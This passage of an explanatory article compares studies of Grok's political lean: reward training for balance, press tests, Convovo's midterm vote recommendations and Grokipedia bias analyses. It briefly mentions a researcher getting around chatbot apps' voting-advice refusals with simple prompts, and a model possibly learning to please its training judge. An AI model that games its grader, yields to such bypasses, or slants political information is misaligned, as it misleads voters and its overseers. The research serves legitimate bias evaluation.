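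They measured this with two scores on 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. Sentiment consistency is higher when the model uses a similar tone and similar standards of evidence for both sides. Helpfulness consistency is higher when it gives full and direct answers. A model that hedges about everything could score well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user wants could do the opposite.

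They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of these, the aim was simply a helpful answer. For the other half, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on the topic. It then placed each of Qwen's attempts on a scale from 1, for left-leaning, to 5, for right-leaning, and judged whether the attempt was useful. Qwen's reward for these prompts was:

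reward = (reward for balance) × (reward for helpfulness)

The reward for balance is highest at 3, the midpoint. Because the two parts of the reward are multiplied, the model can do well only by giving an answer that is both useful and balanced. Suppose that each part runs from 0 to 1. A refusal that was perfectly balanced but completely unhelpful would score 0.5 if the parts were averaged, but it scores 1 × 0 = 0 when they are multiplied.

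Training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5, not Gemini, scored the results, so it is less likely that Qwen had only learned to give answers that Gemini rates highly.

For comparison, Phan and colleagues tested a system prompt on even-handedness that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. It improved sentiment consistency but reduced helpfulness consistency by about as much, so the overall score barely changed. This fits Musk's complaint that prompts weren't enough, although the result for one prompt doesn't rule out that another would work.

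The improvement also carried over to tests with different kinds of questions. On Anthropic's published benchmark of paired political requests, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%. Another test used forced choices, a kind of question absent from Qwen's training, to estimate the value its answers placed on the lives of different groups. Before training, the value implied by its choices was lower for every non-white racial group than for white people. Afterward, the values for all of these groups were much closer to equal.

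Qwen's opinions on policy changed less. Phan and colleagues say that the training made them more centrist, but that they stayed within the same range as before. So a company could make its chatbot treat both sides much more evenly, and the chatbot could still lean left on a political quiz.

Equal treatment has its own problems. The midpoint between two answers that Gemini wrote is only as good as Gemini's portrayal of left and right, so xAI would be relying on Google's model to define the political center. The researchers acknowledge that any imbalance in these reference answers would pass into the trained model. Balance can also mislead where the evidence favors one side, as it does on political violence since 2016. The researchers reply that their method targets only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone, but someone must still decide which positions count as consensus.

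The method can also target positions other than the middle. A developer who gave the highest reward at 4 instead of 3 would train the model to lean somewhat to the right. Phan and colleagues also cite Rozado's finding that modest fine-tuning can move a model to any chosen position on the political spectrum. Training therefore seems to change a model's political lean more reliably than prompts do, but its effects can spread to subjects the developer never considered, as happened when Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on free-market economics.

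In the comparison with other companies' leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average consistency score, 67.5%, and the newer Grok 4.3 had the lowest, 48.4%. On Anthropic's benchmark, Grok 4.3 scored 53%, while every other model that Phan and colleagues list scored at least 82%. They didn't investigate what xAI had changed between the two versions.

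## What measurements in 2026 say about Grok's politics

In June 2026, the Washington Post found that Grok argued the left's case slightly more often than the right's. In October, a research studio called Convovo found that when Grok chose between the two main parties' candidates, it picked the Republican 92% of the time. Both results are probably right, because Grok had very different tasks in the two tests.

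### The Washington Post's test

The Post used political questions that researchers had designed to show how chatbots handle hot-button issues. It asked for answers of 30 words and left personalization off. A reporter then read the answers and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Schorr (2026), in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, gives the results for six companies' models:

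| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Post wrote that OpenAI's model gave a purely right-leaning answer "just once". If that one answer was 3% of the total, there were about 30 questions, which also fits the other percentages. Grok would then have given 12 left-leaning answers, 10 right-leaning ones and 8 that presented both sides.

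Grok's one-sided answers split 12 to 10 toward the left, and the Post wrote that even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. This is very weak evidence that Grok leans left. If each of the 22 answers were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about five times in six.

The same figures are much better evidence that Grok is unusually likely to present the right's position without the left's. It did so about ten times, while no other model did so more than about twice. The model from Gab, the far-right social network, did so about once. But Grok included a right-leaning position less often overall than Gemini did, in 60% of its answers compared with 93%.

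Schorr calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced" of the models. They were equally balanced on average, with the share of left-only answers exceeding the share of right-only answers by 7 percentage points for both. But Gemini presented both sides nearly every time, whereas Grok gave only one side's case in 73% of its answers, and its left-only and right-only answers nearly canceled out. That average doesn't help a person who asks Grok a single question about taxes and gets only a conservative argument, even if Grok would have given a liberal argument about health care.

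Promptfoo's earlier *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found something similar when it compared Grok 4 with three other leading models on a seven-point scale from left to right. All four averaged left of center, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. But Grok was also the most likely to disagree when the other models agreed and to take extreme positions, which can average out to neutral when they fall on opposite sides.

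The 30-word limit may have made one-sided answers more common, since a model has only about 15 words for each side's case. But one-sided answers were avoidable, since Gemini nearly always included both sides. The scoring also depended on a reporter's judgment of what counts as left-leaning. It didn't check whether the positions in an answer were true, so a model could score well by giving two sides to a question that the evidence has settled.

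### Recommendations in the 2026 midterms

Convovo, led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked about candidates instead of issues. On October 21, 2026, about two weeks before the midterm elections, it asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in races for Congress and governor. It used the companies' APIs and let both models search the web. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Convovo asked for one name and told the models, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

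The question named the race but not the candidates, so the models had to find out who was running. Convovo asked each model the question three times for each of 479 races, which gave 1,437 answers per model. 林 (2026) calculated the main counts from Convovo's published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. The row for other candidates below is the total number of answers minus those counts.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
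|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. Grok named a Republican or a Democrat 1,038 times, and 952 of those picks (92%) were Republicans, which made up 66% of all its answers. GPT made 1,111 such picks, of which 1,082 (97%) were Democrats, or 75% of all its answers.

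When Grok chose a candidate, it recommended the Republican 92% of the time. It refused to choose about a quarter of the time, so the prompt produced a Republican recommendation in 66% of all responses. Begeek overstated the result by writing that Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 races, because that percentage excludes the refusals.

GPT and Grok agreed in fewer than 10% of the races. Local politics doesn't explain their choices, because both often chose the candidate who was likely to lose. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report, GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

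Grok usually looked up both candidates, while GPT searched more often for the Democrat and sometimes didn't search for the Republican at all. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and GPT for health care and abortion. Each model's subjects tend to favor the party it went on to recommend. Grok was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a controversy, such as claims of sexual harassment.

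The models also drew on different websites. X appeared in 41% of Grok's answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok also consulted nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia and VoteSmart. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. The last three have content deals with OpenAI.

The voter guide may matter more than its share suggests. Nonpartisan sites mostly list candidates' records and positions, but a guide written for conservative Christians is likely to make clear which candidate they should prefer, which is especially useful when Grok has to name one candidate. This is a guess, but Convovo has published the answers and the searches behind them, so someone could check whether Grok chose Republicans more often when it had read the guide.

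### What happened without search

Convovo later repeated the test with search turned off. In one version it gave the models each candidate's name and party, presumably because a model that can't search may not know who is running. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. In an earlier trial run of 30 races, GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and a Republican once, while Grok made only three choices, all Democrats.

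Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights" and that for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that determines the result. The GPT results support him fairly well, since GPT kept choosing Democrats when it had nothing to read. The Grok results show that how readily Grok recommended anyone depended heavily on the test conditions.

These results don't show that search supplied the Republican preference, because the new version of the test both turned off search and listed the candidates. Listing them should have made the question easier to answer, but it also put the parties' names in the prompt, which may have made it look more like the partisan questions Grok is trained to decline. Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов*, adds that the 30-race sample was too small to establish the cause. The full run has plenty of races but the same design problem.

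Grok could refuse to choose a candidate and still favor one party. Its refusals suggest that it won't choose without something to cite, but they don't show which candidate it would choose if it had to. Its three Democratic picks are far too few to settle that.

Search also isn't fully separate from the model, because Grok writes its own search terms. If it looks up a candidate's record on immigration before her record on health care, the query may already reflect part of the lean. Parikh suspected that both models were searching for reasons to support leans they already had. That is hard to reconcile with his view that search determines Grok's answer, unless the lean shapes what Grok searches for.

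Convovo could help separate these explanations by giving Grok the pages GPT found for each race, and GPT the pages Grok found. If Grok then recommended mostly Democrats, its earlier preference for Republicans came from its sources. If it still recommended mostly Republicans, the preference came from the model or its instructions.

Another uncertainty is the extra input in every request to Grok, about 1,240 tokens (very roughly 900 words of English) that Convovo hadn't written and couldn't read or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". They might include political instructions, or just explain how to use the search tool. xAI has previously published text that it adds to some API requests, so extra text alone isn't suspicious. If the same tokens were present when search was off, they can't have been enough by themselves to make Grok recommend Republicans.

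### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested a developer API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Convovo had also found that the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the question. xAI didn't respond to TechCrunch in time.

Independent evidence supports OpenAI on this point. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the vote. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In Convovo's test, by contrast, GPT named a candidate in more than three-quarters of its answers.

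But the Princeton researchers also found that ChatGPT's answers could be slanted even when they made no recommendation. When ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers moved slightly toward the user's party, by about 0.1 standard deviations. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, not from their sources or tone. The researchers didn't test Grok, so it isn't known whether its app does the same.

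Parikh also replied to OpenAI that he had later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and that the recommendations largely matched those from the API. He argued that the lean could also matter in less direct conversations, such as when someone asks which issues are most important in an election. According to a Pew survey, only 8% of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, and most of those want to know where candidates stand. A model could influence these users without recommending anyone, for example by describing one candidate's record on crime and another's record on health care.

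OpenAI's objection limits what the study can show about ordinary use, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the results. People who use other companies' products built on the API may not have the consumer apps' safeguards. Tests of the consumer versions often measure something else. For example, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested the default versions of six models, including Grok 4.3, on how accurately they explain voting procedures, how they handle disputed claims and which sources they cite.

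### Grokipedia

On October 27, 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had long attacked Wikipedia, which he calls "Wokepedia", and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth." Grokipedia lets researchers study Grok's politics without asking it leading questions or forcing it to choose an answer. They can also compare its articles with Wikipedia's on the same subjects, although Wikipedia isn't a politically neutral baseline.

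For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) copied 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia, in the first days after its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted the text from Wikipedia. Some passages without such a notice were also identical to Wikipedia's. An article about an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia's than other articles did.

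A larger share of Grokipedia's citations also went to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias using the editors' ratings of frequently discussed sources. Sources rated generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, and those rated generally unreliable made up 2.9% and 5.4%. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These counts are tiny for an encyclopedia of that size, but they suggest that nobody was screening out the worst sources.

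Musk would presumably object that Wikipedia's editors, whose judgment he disputes, wrote the list. (Triedman also does contract work for a Wikimedia company, although he did this study independently.) The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that other academics had compiled from several expert ratings. High-scoring sources made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, so the difference doesn't depend on Wikipedia's standards alone.

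Not all of the changes were for the worse. Among each encyclopedia's 100 most-cited websites, Grokipedia had fewer mainstream news outlets than Wikipedia (29 against 40) but many more academic sources (19 against 2). It also relied more on social networks, including X. This resembles xAI's instruction to the @grok bot to distrust the media, though nobody outside the company knows what instructions it used for the encyclopedia.

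#### Biographies of American politicians

A different set of sources doesn't have to produce a political slant. To look for one, Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 current and former politicians on both sites. The latest versions date from November 8, 2026, five days after the midterms. For every sentence, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives, and separately the probability that the author supported liberals. Koch and Posztos then calculated:

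lean = average probability of "supports conservatives" − average probability of "supports liberals"

shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

A positive shift means that Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative person had written it. Nine in ten Republican biographies shifted right. The average shift was about 0.125 among those the researchers followed from February to November. Democratic biographies shifted left about as often as right, and their average shift was zero. Across all 98,013 biographies on both sites in February, most of them not about American politicians, the average shift was 0.002.

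Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, is a typical case. Both encyclopedias report that he signed a law against most abortions in 2019, but Grokipedia begins the sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier assigned a probability close to one that a conservative had written Grokipedia's sentence, and close to zero that one had written Wikipedia's. Those probabilities seem too extreme, since a liberal journalist could also have called DeWine a pro-life advocate. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing his positions, so some of the shift may come from Grok writing more about what politicians believe.

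They also compared the biographies with how 1,022 of the politicians had voted in Congress. A standard score summarizes these votes, with negative numbers for liberals and positive ones for conservatives. The shift followed this score closely:

expected shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 would shift right by about 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 would shift left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum "rather than favoring a party". They suggest Grok may write about each politician the way that person's supporters would.

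The stretching is real, but the formula also contains a push to the right. A politician with a score of zero is still expected to shift 0.067 to the right. The expected shift doesn't reach zero until a score of about −0.3, so moderate Democrats shift right along with the Republicans, and only the more liberal Democrats shift left. A politician halfway to the conservative end moves almost four times as far as one halfway to the liberal end. If Grok is writing in supporters' voices, it does so more strongly for conservatives.

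Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia favors the Republicans Musk backed over other Republicans. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in other contested races. The average shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few politicians, the study could have missed a small difference, but it rules out an extra shift more than half as large as the other Republicans' average.

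#### Grok as a judge of Grokipedia

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) collected articles from both encyclopedias on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4 rate each article's neutrality on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in the politician's favor).

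The judges called 39% of the articles Grok wrote for Grokipedia biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those from parties that support LGBT rights. Wikipedia's somewhat favored politicians from parties that are liberal on LGBT rights and immigration. The politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings for Grokipedia but only 6% for Wikipedia.

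All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues found Grok's rating striking because a version of Grok had written Grokipedia's text. The result suggests that the slant doesn't just reflect disagreement between rival companies' models. But the difference between the two encyclopedias was smallest in Grok's ratings, at 0.04 points in the average size of the bias, compared with 0.24 in Claude's. Grok rated 66% of Grokipedia's articles as neutral and 70% of Wikipedia's.

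A model can write a slanted article and still recognize the slant afterward, because the two tasks come with different instructions. xAI may have told Grok to correct Wikipedia's supposed bias as it wrote. Vlahos and colleagues gave the judges a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. That could have favored Wikipedia, so they removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same, and very few switched from one direction of bias to the other.

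### Companies' tests and claims

On Anthropic's political bias benchmark, which uses paired political requests, Grok 4.3 scored lowest of the models that Phan and colleagues listed. Anthropic has trained Claude to be even-handed, which may help it on this test, but that can't explain why Grok also scored far below models from other companies, including a fairly small one from Alibaba.

xAI's owner has preferred to promote particular answers. Fox News reported that when the beta version of Grok 4.20 came out, Musk and X presented it as the least "politically correct" chatbot in terms of liberal bias. Musk and other users posted its "non woke" answers beside those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. People choose such examples because they are striking. They show that Grok can give a conservative answer where its rivals don't, but not how often it does.

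Ordinary users' opinions are a useful check on both kinds of evidence. In a study described by Stanford's business school, more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all of the models as leaning left. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a coauthor of the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, appears to discuss the same study and reports that people judged Grok the most left-wing model on contentious questions. The study covered models released by late summer 2025, so its result may not apply to the versions that the Post and Convovo tested in 2026.

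### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Grok version | Search | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ratings (*AI’s Political Architecture*) | Released by late summer 2025 | Unclear | Answers like those users see | Most left-wing model on contentious questions |
| Promptfoo | Grok 4 | Unclear | Positions on a seven-point scale | Left of center, but close to neutral on average |
| Anthropic's benchmark, run by Phan and colleagues | Grok 4.3 | Unclear | Answers to paired requests | 53%, the lowest score listed |
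| Washington Post (Schorr) | Not named | Unclear | 30 words | 40% left only, 33% right only, 27% both |
| Convovo, main test (林) | Grok 4.7 | On | One candidate's name | Republicans in 92% of two-party picks and 66% of all answers |
| Convovo, candidates listed (林) | Grok 4.7 | Off | One candidate's name | Refused all three times in 441 of 479 races |
| Vlahos and colleagues | Grokipedia, March 2026 | Does not apply | Encyclopedia articles | Less neutral than Wikipedia, and kinder to the economic right |
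| Koch and Posztos | Grokipedia, November 2026 | Does not apply | Encyclopedia articles | Republicans shifted right, Democrats unmoved on average |

The largest disagreement is between the Post's nearly even split and Convovo's 92%. Some of it may come from the sources Grok found and some from changes between versions, but a forced choice would also exaggerate even a small preference. A voter who likes the Republican Party only slightly better than the Democratic Party may vote Republican in every race, because the parties' positions hardly change from one district to the next. Grok's 92% and GPT's 97% therefore show that each model's preference was consistent under those conditions, not that it was strong.

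The Post's test had the opposite weakness. It added up answers on different issues, so a conservative answer on one could cancel a liberal answer on another. Anthropic's benchmark avoids this by comparing the two sides on the same issue. This may be why Grok looked fairly balanced in the Post's test and very unbalanced in Anthropic's. If Grok argues forcefully for the left on some issues and for the right on others, its average will be moderate even though it treats many pairs of requests unequally.

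The results from 2025 are harder to reconcile with the newer ones. People in the Stanford study saw Grok as the most left-wing model, whereas Promptfoo found it was one of the two closest to neutral. The studies used different questions and judges, and perhaps different versions of Grok. The New York Times also found that Grok's answers that summer depended on its system prompt. A researcher who tested Grok without xAI's editorial prompt could easily have found a more left-leaning model than the one people were using on X.

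Academic studies don't agree either. Vlahos and colleagues cite a study from 2024, when Grok was much newer, that places it in the left-leaning majority of models, and one from 2026 that identifies it as the only right-leaning model among eight. The 2026 study had the models play roles over several turns of conversation. In an earlier comparison described by Antipov, which used party platforms from eight countries, Grok departed most often from the preferences that the other models shared. That fits Promptfoo's description of Grok as contrarian, but it doesn't show whether Grok leans left or right.

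The two recent Grokipedia studies measured different things, and their findings on liberal politicians seem to conflict. Koch and Posztos found that the biographies of the most liberal Americans sound more liberal on Grokipedia. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia is harsher toward politicians from socially liberal parties, but they studied politicians from many countries and assigned each one the views of their party. They also measured whether an article was favorable, which isn't quite the same as whether its author sounds liberal, since an article can describe a senator's progressive record at length and still be unfavorable to her.

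The choice of test could soon have legal consequences. According to Antipov, the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed treating ideological bias in AI as a possible unfair practice, although people still dispute how to measure it. Regulators who looked only at the average in the Post's results would have to treat Grok and Gemini alike, but if they expected both sides in every answer, Gemini would fail on 7% of the questions and Grok on 73%.
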